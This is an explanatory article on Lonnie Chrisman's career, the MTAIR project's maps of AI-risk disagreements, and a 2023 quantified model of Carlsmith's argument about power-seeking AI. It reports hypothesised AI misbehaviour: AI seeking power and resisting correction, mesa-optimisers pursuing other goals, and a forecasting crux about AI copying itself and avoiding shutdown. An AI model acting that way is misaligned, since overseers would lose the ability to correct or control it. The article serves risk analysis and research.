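# Lonnie Chrisman and the Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk

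## Lonnie Chrisman's career, from robot learning to decision modelling

Lonnie Chrisman is a computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Lumina Decision Systems, which makes Analytica, a program for building quantitative models of decisions. In "A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk", an article published in August 2023, he, Sammy Martin and Aryeh Englander tried to calculate how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's potential. The article is part of a larger project, Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), whose members map the disputed claims in arguments about AI and try to put numbers on them. Chrisman came to AI risk from modelling, having spent most of his career on the more general problem of how a machine or a person should act on incomplete information.

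Chrisman earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1987 and stayed for a year of graduate study in machine learning under Stuart Russell, who later wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping advanced AI under human control. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where Reid Simmons and Tom Mitchell supervised his doctorate in AI. He received the doctorate in 1996, according to the *Biography* page on his website.

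Chrisman writes in *Research* that at Carnegie Mellon he mainly studied how an agent can act, plan and learn when its perception is incomplete and noisy. A robot's sensing often took as long as its movements, so a good plan had to include both. This led him to probabilistic inference, which means calculating how likely different unseen states of the world are, given what one has observed. He calls it the unifying component of his career.

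### The robot and the charger

Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, addressed a weakness of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take. The usual algorithms learned to choose an action based only on what the robot perceived at that moment. This is a problem when two situations look the same but call for different actions, which is called perceptual aliasing. Chrisman's example is a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, which it cannot see.

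More practice does not fix this problem. Suppose backing up earns 10 points when the charger is there and loses 10 when it is not, and each case occurs half the time. A robot that learns from its immediate view treats both cases as the same, so its estimate of the value of backing up settles near zero, which is wrong in both cases.

Chrisman's remedy was to have the robot learn a second thing alongside the policy: a predictive model of the parts of the world it cannot see. Such a model consists of a set of hidden states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. With these the robot can keep a running probability for every state. After an action *a* and a new reading *o*, the standard rule for the new probability of a state *s′* is

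b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where b(s) is the probability of state *s* before the action, and a final rescaling makes the results add up to one.

An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. The robot sees the charger ahead and makes a half-turn, which succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. The camera then detects no charger. This happens 90% of the time when the charger is behind the robot, and 30% of the time when the charger is in front and the camera misses it. The probability that the charger is now behind is 0.8 × 0.9 divided by (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 92%, so the robot can back up with some confidence. The current view alone would not be enough to reach this figure, which also depends on what the robot saw and did earlier.

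The robot isn't told which hidden states exist, so Chrisman's program had to discover the distinctions that matter by gathering statistics over many steps and then splitting states. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum objected that this method and several like it need a very large number of training steps. He used Chrisman's own test, a simulated spaceship docking task in which some sensors gave wrong values 30% of the time and various actions failed 20, 30 or 70% of the time. Chrisman's method took almost 8,000 steps to learn the task. McCallum's alternative, which stores the raw history of actions, readings and rewards and looks for past moments when the preceding events matched the most recent ones, needed fewer than 1,000.

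McCallum's explanation is that a learner with the wrong set of states assigns its experience to the wrong states, and cannot reuse that experience once it redraws them. This is a criticism of the speed of Chrisman's method more than of the idea of modelling hidden states. The policy from McCallum's faster method was not quite optimal. McCallum thought such shortfalls arose mainly because his method could not separate noise from real structure, and making that separation is a large part of what a probabilistic model is for.

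A decision model with hidden states and noisy readings is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and it was used in operations research before AI researchers took it up. Lumina credits Chrisman with the first paper in the AI literature to use one. Chrisman himself writes that his 1991 conference paper "is believed to be" the first published one, and adds that Sven Koenig had already used a POMDP in an unpublished master's thesis at Berkeley. In that paper, *Sensible Planning*, Chrisman and Simmons (1991) scheduled a robot's sensing along with its movements and kept the computation manageable by using a fixed sensing policy. They presented the approach as an application of the Markov decision process; a symposium paper that Chrisman wrote the next year has "partially observed" in its title. More widely, the roboticist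 Leslie Kaelbling is usually credited with bringing POMDPs into AI.

Chrisman's other work in these years ranged from neural networks for language to navigation for a lunar rover. In *Presentations, Videos, Podcast interviews*, Chrisman lists three papers from 1995 and 1996 on lower and upper probabilities, which let someone who cannot settle on a single probability give a pair of bounds instead, for instance that the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. This work bears on the later dispute about AI risk because the 2023 article also deals with how to treat doubt about a probability, though in a different mathematical form.

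### Lumina, Ask Jeeves and Stanford

Max Henrion and Brian Arnold founded Lumina in 1991. Lumina's *Meet the team* names Henrion as the originator of Analytica. He had developed its predecessor, Demos, as a doctoral student and then a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Chrisman joined Lumina as director of engineering in 1996.

In 1997, at a non-profit organisation close to Lumina, he built web tools for eliciting probabilities from experts. The tools led experts through an interactive procedure meant to counter anchoring (staying too near the first number that comes to mind) and overconfidence (giving ranges that are too narrow). Models of new situations depend on these judgements, and later calculation cannot correct a bad one.

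He also worked on Advisor, software that applied Lumina's methods for large corporate decisions to everyday ones, such as which product to buy. Ask Jeeves, an early internet search company, acquired the technology in 1999, and Chrisman joined the company. Until 2002 he led development of Advisor and a second product, Answers from Databases, which searched a database for products in response to questions in English. A shopper could ask, for example, for a colour laser printer that held 500 sheets of paper. According to Chrisman, the system worked quite well because the domain was so narrow.

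He then returned to research for a year, in Pat Langley's Computational Learning Lab at Stanford. He worked on causal discovery in biology, particularly how genes regulate one another inside a cell. When the activity of two genes rises and falls together, either may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Chrisman combined measurements of gene activity with existing biological knowledge and used a random sampling method to weigh the evidence for each causal hypothesis. On his Lumina author page, *Lonnie Chrisman*, he says he developed a statistical framework in 2002 for testing whether data support a causal hypothesis. In 2003 he went back to Lumina as chief technology officer, and he has run the development of Analytica since.

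### Influence diagrams, Monte Carlo simulation and Analytica

An influence diagram represents a decision as a set of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are decisions, uncertain quantities and outcomes, and the arrows show which ones influence which. If a company is considering launching a kind of product nobody has sold before, its diagram needs only a decision (launch or not), an uncertain quantity (the number of buyers) and an outcome (profit). Arrows run from the decision and the number of buyers to profit. No arrow runs from the number of buyers to the decision, because the company has to decide before it knows how many people will buy.

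Each node contains a number or a formula. Suppose each buyer brings in $50 and a launch costs $2 million. Profit is then 50 × buyers − 2,000,000 after a launch and zero otherwise. There are no past sales to go by, but the marketing staff think the number of buyers is as likely to be above 30,000 as below, and they are 90% sure it is between 5,000 and 180,000.

If the company puts the middle estimate into the formula, the result is a loss of $500,000, and it drops the product. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer instead draws a number of buyers at random from the whole distribution the staff have described, calculates the profit, and repeats this thousands of times. With a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, about 60% of the draws end in a loss, but the rare, very large successes raise the average to a profit of roughly $700,000. A company that can afford the gamble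 would therefore go ahead with the product, even though the staff's beliefs are the same.

The model also gives the value of further information. If the company knew the number of buyers beforehand, it would launch only if the product would be profitable, and that knowledge would be worth about $650,000 on average. The company should not pay more than this for a market test.

In Analytica, the user draws the diagram and writes a definition into each node, and the program works out the order of calculation and runs the simulation. A node can contain its own diagram, so a model with hundreds of variables can still open on a page that a newcomer can read. If the company wants to look at five countries instead of one, the user replaces the number of buyers with a table by country and doesn't have to change the profit formula.

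The usual alternative is a spreadsheet. In a review of Analytica published by INFORMS (2008), the professional society for operations research, the reviewer recalled that as spreadsheet models grew more complex, only their author still understood them. This hardly matters for one person's budget, but when people disagree, a model they can all read may help them find out which assumption they disagree about.

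### Deciding without precedent

Chrisman says his research over the past few decades has focused on how computers can help with decisions "in situations with little or no historical precedent", such as a project that nobody has attempted, a new government policy, or a world changed by new technology, new regulations or a pandemic. In such cases the past does not predict the future, which he points out violates the basic premise of machine learning, his own field. A learning program finds regularities in past cases and extends them to new ones, so it cannot help when no relevant cases exist. People may still know a good deal about parts of the problem, such as what a product costs to make and how many people have a use for it, and a model lets them combine what they know.

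Between February and April 2020, Chrisman wrote eight posts on COVID-19 for Lumina's blog, including an estimate of that year's deaths in the United States, an updated forecast, a model of how social isolation would affect the spread, and a critique of another group's model.

The approach is appealing because it can be used without past cases, but without them nobody can check whether the marketing staff's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, or whether the diagram is missing an important arrow. During a pandemic, a modeller can at least correct the forecast using daily figures. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, so the case for a model there has to rest much more on how well it exposes the assumptions than on any record of accuracy.

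### Talks and writing on AI, 2023 to 2025

Since 2023 Chrisman has spoken and written mostly about what language models can do, especially for decision modelling. In August 2023 he and Ryan Chin published a two-part article on programming a computer in plain English by prompting a language model. Chin was a student intern who, according to Lumina, worked with Chrisman that year on an AI assistant for Analytica. Chrisman presented the assistant, called Assista, at Risk Awareness Week in October 2024, in a webinar that Lumina's *Demo of Assista, the new AI assistant in Analytica* announced for February 2025, and to the Society of Decision Professionals (SDP) in Vancouver in March 2025.

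Lumina's documentation page *Assista* describes how the tool answers a request. A language model first works out what kind of help the user wants. The server then searches Analytica's manual and the user's own model for relevant material and sends it, with tailored instructions, to a language model that writes the answer. In the 2025 version, this second model was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded. If the server detects a mistake, it sends the answer back for a second attempt. Assista could explain a model, write definitions and add variables, but it could do little to interpret results because it did not read the numbers in them. Lumina described it as "often quite helpful -- and sometimes not" for turning a messy problem into an influence diagram, a task that is hard for people too.

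This use of machine learning is consistent with the limits Chrisman stresses. The language model helps an analyst set out the structure of the problem, but it does not predict how an unprecedented venture will turn out, and the analyst is responsible for the content. The abstract of Chrisman's August 2025 talk for SDP Australasia, *AI as a Collaborative Partner in Decision Modelling*, describes the same division of labour, with AI speeding up the work and human expertise at the centre. A month later he gave a keynote at the SiRAcon conference in Boston titled "Is AI the biggest risk to risk analysis-- or its future?"

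His solo writing on AI includes *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, a November 2023 post on Lumina's blog. It describes an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which 652 people took part in an online version of Alan Turing's imitation game. The most successful version of GPT-4 passed as human 41% of the time, compared with 63% for real people, so the experimenters concluded that it had not passed. Chrisman added that few people now treat the test as a literal criterion of intelligence, since a machine that gave itself away by being too clever would fail it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) later reported that interrogators judged GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, to be the human 73% of the time.

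He has said far less on his own about catastrophe. Lumina credits him with a case study on its website, *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, but the text is unsigned and mostly reports the worries of others. According to the case study, some AI researchers are seriously worried about human control of advanced AI, it is unclear whether anyone can design controls that keep such systems aligned with human goals, and Chrisman and Henrion are among those working with Englander to quantify the risk. It gives no probability. Chrisman appears to have published no estimate of his own, and his part in building a model does not reveal one, because the results of such a model depend on the judgements each user enters.

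## The MTAIR project's diagrams of disagreements about AI risk

The project Chrisman joined grew out of a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. In *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (2019), they observed that writers on AI risk had produced many arguments but had done little to explain why someone would favour one over another. Their diagram mapped the cruxes in debates about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. A crux is a disputed claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it.

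Each box held a hypothesis, a research approach or a scenario, and arrows showed which boxes supported or weakened others. One hypothesis was that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in every area, would act like a single agent pursuing goals. Another was that a collection of separate AI services would outperform any single system. Others concerned whether current machine learning methods would scale to human level, whether capabilities would jump suddenly, and whether small problems could pile up as AI gained influence.

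Cottier and Shah acknowledged that the map was not comprehensive, and readers soon found gaps. It left out when AGI might arrive, deliberate misuse of AI, and whether AI researchers would be careful of their own accord. One reader noticed that the map had no arrow from AI services to the box about correcting course through feedback, although better tools would presumably help people do that. When another reader questioned an arrow, the reply was that the alternative connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A one-page diagram has to leave out weak connections, but readers cannot tell whether a missing connection was judged weak or overlooked.

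The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project aimed to enlarge the map and turn it into a quantitative model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and members from outside the laboratory were volunteers. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined the team. On 28 July 2021, the team began publishing a preliminary version on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety. The contents page, Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), lists eight posts, most on separate parts of the map. In June 2022, Sam Clarke, Cottier, Englander, Eth, Manheim, Sammy Martin and Issa Rice brought the work together in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

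Chrisman is not among them, and the introduction to the 2021 sequence does not list him as a team member either. The team drew its diagrams in Analytica, the software he develops. According to Lumina, he and Max Henrion, the company's chief executive, joined only later, to help Englander put numbers on parts of a map that other people had designed.

### How to read the map

The map consists of variable nodes and modules. A variable node, drawn as an oval or a rounded rectangle, stands for a hypothesis, a crux or another quantity of interest. A module has a bold outline and contains its own diagram. Small squares are logic nodes that combine claims. An AND node is true only if all its inputs are true, an OR node is true if at least one input is true, and a NOT node reverses its input.

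An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the estimate for B, whether or not A causes B. For example, some people take the evolution of human intelligence as evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence by other means. An arrow can therefore run from a claim about evolution to an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, even though evolution is not a step in building it.

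This matters to anyone using the map to choose a policy. Acting on A will change B if A causes B, but it may not if A is only evidence about B, just as warming a thermometer does not heat the room.

The arrows never form a loop, so a computer can work through the map in order, from the inputs to the outcomes. This also means the map cannot directly represent feedback, such as early AI speeding up the research that leads to later AI. A modeller who wants to include feedback has to split the process into successive stages.

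### From hardware to catastrophe

The top-level diagram has its inputs on the left. They cover progress in neuroscience, computer hardware and AI, and the race to build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the map's term for the advanced AI whose arrival and effects it models. Another module contains analogies, such as the one with evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence.

The middle of the diagram includes modules on the possible paths to HLMI, on takeoff (how fast capabilities grow and whether they jump), and on mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a system that is itself an optimiser, possibly for a different goal. Cottier and Shah's example was natural selection, which optimised for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who pursue pleasure even when it does nothing for their fitness. The top of the diagram shows research agendas that might make HLMI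 safer.

The right side of the map shows how efforts to prevent a misaligned HLMI could fail. Researchers can align it in advance, or people can correct its course as they go, for instance because they have built it to accept correction. Misalignment persists only if both safeguards fail. Suppose a user thinks alignment in advance has a 60% chance of failing, and that correction would then fail half the time. The probability of a misaligned HLMI is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The 50% has to be the chance that correction fails when alignment in advance has already failed. Those cases are probably harder to correct, so a user who forgets this condition will tend to get too low an answer.

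The diagram ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single HLMI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. The other is a gradual loss of control, which can happen without anyone seizing power.

### Following one disagreement through the map

The team's own example begins with whether HLMI will be agentive, meaning that it will pursue goals. This affects how plausible it is that HLMI will try to modify itself or design a successor. If such attempts can succeed, they make a very fast takeoff more likely, which in turn affects the probability of catastrophe.

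An example with invented numbers shows what a quantified map would add. Ana thinks HLMI is 80% likely to be agentive and Omar thinks 20%, but they agree on everything else. They think an agentive HLMI would be 90% likely to try to improve itself, and a non-agentive one 10% likely. An attempt would have a 50% chance of working, and if it worked, takeoff would be fast. The chance of catastrophe would be 40% after a fast takeoff and 10% after a slower one.

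For Ana, the probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. She gives an attempt a 50% chance of working, so her probability of a fast takeoff is 37%. Her probability of catastrophe is then 0.37 × 0.4 + 0.63 × 0.1, or about 21%. Omar's is about 14%. They differ by 60 points on agency but by only 7 points on catastrophe. If Ana keeps her view on agency but lowers the chance that an attempt works from 50% to 20%, her probability of catastrophe also falls to about 14%. That 30-point change lowers it about as much as a 60-point change on agency would, even though agency is what she and Omar argue about.

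The result depends on the arrows as well as the numbers. Here, agency affects catastrophe only through takeoff. Cottier and Shah's map also had an arrow from agentive AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically. Adding a second path like this would widen the gap between Ana and Omar again.

Experts do seem to disagree about AI agency. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Views on whether future AIs will have their own goals, and on whether people can always turn them off, were among the most strongly correlated with other beliefs about AI safety. This is consistent with the map, but a correlation can't show which belief came first. Someone may doubt the risk for other reasons and then be drawn to the view that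 AI is a tool.

### The plan to ask the experts

In the second phase, the team planned to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and use Monte Carlo simulation on the map to calculate the probability of each catastrophe. A user could then ask, for example, how much more valuable a line of alignment research would be if hardware improved faster than expected.

Manheim explained in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post of the sequence, why a questionnaire would not work. Asking when HLMI will arrive is of little use if respondents mean different things by the term or reject the concept. Asking about mesa-optimisers could also bias the results, because people who are not already worried about them may be unable to give a useful answer.

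The team therefore started with pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the grouping aloud. If two experts make different piles, they may be using different concepts, and it helps to know this before asking them for numerical estimates. When Manheim wrote, the team had tried this only internally and had not worked out how to summarise the results.

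He also wanted the model to allow for "meta-uncertainties", doubts that don't belong to any single node, such as how reliable long-term forecasts are and whether the map has the right structure. The 2023 article *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses the term more narrowly, to mean a probability distribution over probability estimates.

The team does not appear to have published a version of the whole map with experts' probabilities. The 2023 article quantifies one argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, using estimates from reviewers whom the funder Open Philanthropy had already consulted. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative. They say one obstacle to networks of this kind is that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts.

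### Oil platforms and the case for shared models

A model might be useful even if its numbers are poor. In the 2023 article, Chrisman, Martin and Englander argue that people drift into advocacy on poorly understood subjects, and that the two sides of the AI risk debate cannot get their ideas across to each other. They think a shared model moves the discussion to specific assumptions, and they cite a dispute about oil platforms as evidence.

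Southern California had 27 offshore oil and gas platforms nearing the end of their productive lives. The leases required the owners to remove them completely, which would cost more than $1 billion and destroy the marine life on the underwater structures. The alternative, known as rigs to reefs, was to cut each platform off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef. At the state's request, the California Ocean Science Trust commissioned a study, and Henrion and his colleague Surya Swamy built a model for it in Analytica.

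Henrion (2015) describes the model in *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders*. It scored each option from 0 to 100 on eight attributes, including cost, fish, marine mammals and strict compliance with the leases. Users weighted each attribute by how much they valued a change from its worst outcome to its best, and the model added up the weighted scores. The team then took the largest platform and varied one weight at a time. Only the weight on strict compliance could, by itself, make complete removal the better choice, because partial removal was cheaper and in most respects better for the environment. People could therefore disagree about the importance of any other single attribute without changing the recommendation.

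According to the 2023 article, 20 of the 22 organisations involved eventually agreed on the same plan. Henrion writes only that most stakeholders "tended to support" partial removal once its advantages became clear. In 2010 the California legislature almost unanimously passed AB 2503, a bill allowing partial removal.

The agreement had little effect on the platforms. Willon (2021), in *Failures of California's first plan to stop offshore oil drilling cast shadow*, reported that not one oil company had applied to use the law. State senator Bob Hertzberg blamed political compromises that had made the permit process almost unworkable. The law allows partial removal only if a state council finds a net benefit to the marine environment, according to the Environmental Defense Center's *Oil Platform Decommissioning*. The council therefore has to revisit, for each platform, a question the model was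 supposed to have helped settle. Hecht (2010) noted in the autumn after the study that opponents still doubted the environmental benefits.

The platform dispute was also easier than the one about AI. Stakeholders differed mainly in what they valued, and the weights they gave those values affected the recommendation far more than uncertainty about costs did. The modellers could estimate the costs partly from experience in the Gulf of Mexico. There were also savings to share, part of which the law gave to the state. People who disagree about AI risk mostly want to avoid the same catastrophe but differ over how likely it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the premises in debates about AI, found that disputes over existential risk depend more on causal claims and forecasts than on facts. A map can set out such claims, but nobody can look up whether they are true.

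### Forecasters who stayed apart

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 is closer to the AI case. It brought together 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were experts on particular risks and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

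The superforecasters and the experts remained far apart on AI risk. The 2023 article points out that they agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI, and suggests that the disagreement may come from the superforecasters' more general scepticism about arguments for AI risk.

In April and May 2023 the institute studied this with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes eight weeks of reading, debate and forecasting. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

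Both groups also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

This is evidence against the diagnosis in the 2023 article. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so poor communication does not explain why they kept disagreeing. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group was thinking of how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the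 future. MTAIR's map consists of such arguments, and showing them clearly in a diagram does not give a sceptic a reason to trust them.

The experiment was small, and its participants compared forecasts instead of working through a common model, so it does not test the proposal directly. It also found agreement that a single probability would have hidden. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or well-being. They disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A model that covers catastrophe only up to 2070 or 2100 cannot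 distinguish someone who expects it later from someone who does not expect it at all.

Of the original tournament's 172 questions, 38 have since been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

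These results weaken the assumption that change will be slow, at least for AI, but they do not show whose estimate of catastrophe is right. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and renewable energy. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and the long-term risk they predicted.

### AMTAIR and automated mapping

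Valentin Meyer estimates in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of his thesis, that mapping arguments by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert work for a single formal model. He bases this on team reports and the complexity of the models. The thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models to do most of this work.

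The program works in two stages. First, a language model reads a text and outlines its claims and which ones influence which, and a person can check this outline. The program then lists the probabilities the structure requires, and the language model looks for them in the text, turning phrases such as "very likely" into numbers. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no claims needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and few authors supply them all. Meyer's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, describes filling gaps with the value that requires the fewest assumptions, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. He calls such estimates conservative, but if a text's author believed that a step had a 5% chance, the default would be ten times that.

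In the first attempts, half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and different runs produced different structures. Meyer then separated the search for structure from the search for probabilities, and he reports that the resulting system extracted complex models, including Carlsmith's argument, in minutes instead of weeks. He describes the validation as preliminary, and a later chapter, *Discussion*, only proposes tests with contradictory or deceptive texts.

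In the thesis, Meyer lists probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps and gives their product as about 5%, but the listed figures multiply to 6.4%. The footnotes to the list contain different figures, which multiply to 4.5%. Errors like these are much harder to find in a network with hundreds of numbers than in a chain of six.

Meyer's best argument for the system is that people rarely map complex arguments at all, so the alternative to an imperfect draft is usually no map. He also found that when the program failed to identify how two claims were related, the source itself was often ambiguous. A draft can be useful as long as someone who knows the argument reviews it, though the review uses up some of the time that automation saves.

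## The 2023 model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Martin, Chrisman and Englander based their model on an argument by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith asked how likely people are to lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070, with an existential catastrophe as the result. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

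The worry starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI agent with slightly wrong goals would achieve more of them with money, computers and freedom from interference, so it would have a reason to resist people who tried to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread and cannot outwit the people containing it.

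His argument is about APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. They are also strategically aware, meaning they understand fairly accurately what they could do if they gained power over people.

### Carlsmith's six steps

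Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six claims. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Making APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
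4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability of all six is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The two 40% figures lower the result most. On the difficulty of alignment, Carlsmith thought training systems against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that developers would have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system they distrusted. On the loss of human power, he pointed out that a loss of $1 trillion, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

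He did not put much weight on the total, which ranged from about 1% to 40% when he entered his most optimistic and most pessimistic figures. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the total as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six claims being true.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress cannot explain the whole change, because raising the first probability from 65% to 100% and keeping the others the same gives a product of only 7.9%. He had presumably also become more pessimistic about a later step.

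### The model in Analytica

The authors turned the six probabilities into sliders on a web page. The model then shows the probability that each stage and all earlier ones come true. The calculation contains no dates, so the user picks a time frame, such as "by 2070", and has to keep it in mind when setting the sliders.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists seven conditions in its prose, but the model has only six inputs. There is no slider for the condition that people will build and deploy misaligned APS systems even though alignment is hard, so a user has to allow for it when answering another question. The fourth claim is also worded differently from Carlsmith's. His is that AI systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage, while the one in the prose is that they will be capable of causing a global catastrophe. A system may be capable of something it never does, so a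 user who follows the prose will tend to enter a higher number.

The authors propose three tests of a good model. The first is transparency, meaning that someone who knows the subject should be able to see what the model calculates, how, and from which assumptions. They think ordinary computer code fails this test because experts on a subject are often not programmers. The second is interactivity, so that people can try their own assumptions. The third is an explicit treatment of uncertainty, because a forecast that humanity will probably survive leaves out the unlikely outcomes that matter most. They recommend Analytica, which Chrisman's company sells, and say it meets all three tests. The free edition of Analytica only lets users build models with up to 101 objects, but it can open and run this one, which has roughly 150.

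### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities. The 2023 article dates the reviews to August 2022, but Carlsmith (2021) posted *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in December 2021. He added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. Most of these estimates are therefore older than ChatGPT. In October 2023, after the article came out, he added reviews by 21 superforecasters.

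Nine of the first twelve reviewers gave a figure for all six questions. Their answers differ enormously:

| Question | Carlsmith | Median of the nine | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 25% and 90% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% and 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 65% | 0.1% and 80% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 63% | 10% and 90% |
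| Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 0.5% and 95% |
| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 50% and 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 9.6% | 0.00002% and 44% |

The reported median among the reviewers is 9.15%. This figure most likely comes from combining the median answer to each question, rather than from taking the median of the reviewers' overall estimates. Half of the twelve reviewers put the overall risk at 2% or less, while multiplying the median answers in the table gives 9.6%, which is much closer to the reported figure. The model also has a setting that uses the median answer to each question.

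Few reviewers gave answers near the median at every step. A reviewer who thinks five of the steps are likely and one very unlikely gets a low product, but that one answer hardly affects the medians. Multiplying each of the nine reviewers' own answers first, then taking the median of the products, gives 3.5%. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things, and the lower figure better represents what a typical reviewer believed.

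Some reviewers also thought the risk was higher than their six answers implied. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland's answers multiply to 30%, but he predicted a 35–40% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, and he put the overall risk at 65%. He and other reviewers worried that dividing a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Carlsmith had tried to check for this by cutting the argument to three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

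### Turning disagreement into a distribution

The authors doubted that anyone could base a credible decision on a single average of such different opinions, so they treated the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample from a wider range of possible expert opinion and used the model to estimate that range.

The model first converts each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, and values near 0% or 100% become large negative or positive numbers. The model then measures the spread of the reviewers' log-odds and uses a normal distribution with that spread, centered on their median. Converting this distribution back into probabilities gives a logit-normal distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%.

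The nine reviewers in the table gave a median answer of 50% to the question of whether humanity loses power, and their log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2.4. About two thirds of the fitted distribution lies between 8% and 92%, so it rules out very little. Without the philosopher David Thorstad, who answered 0.5%, that range narrows to 23% to 85%.

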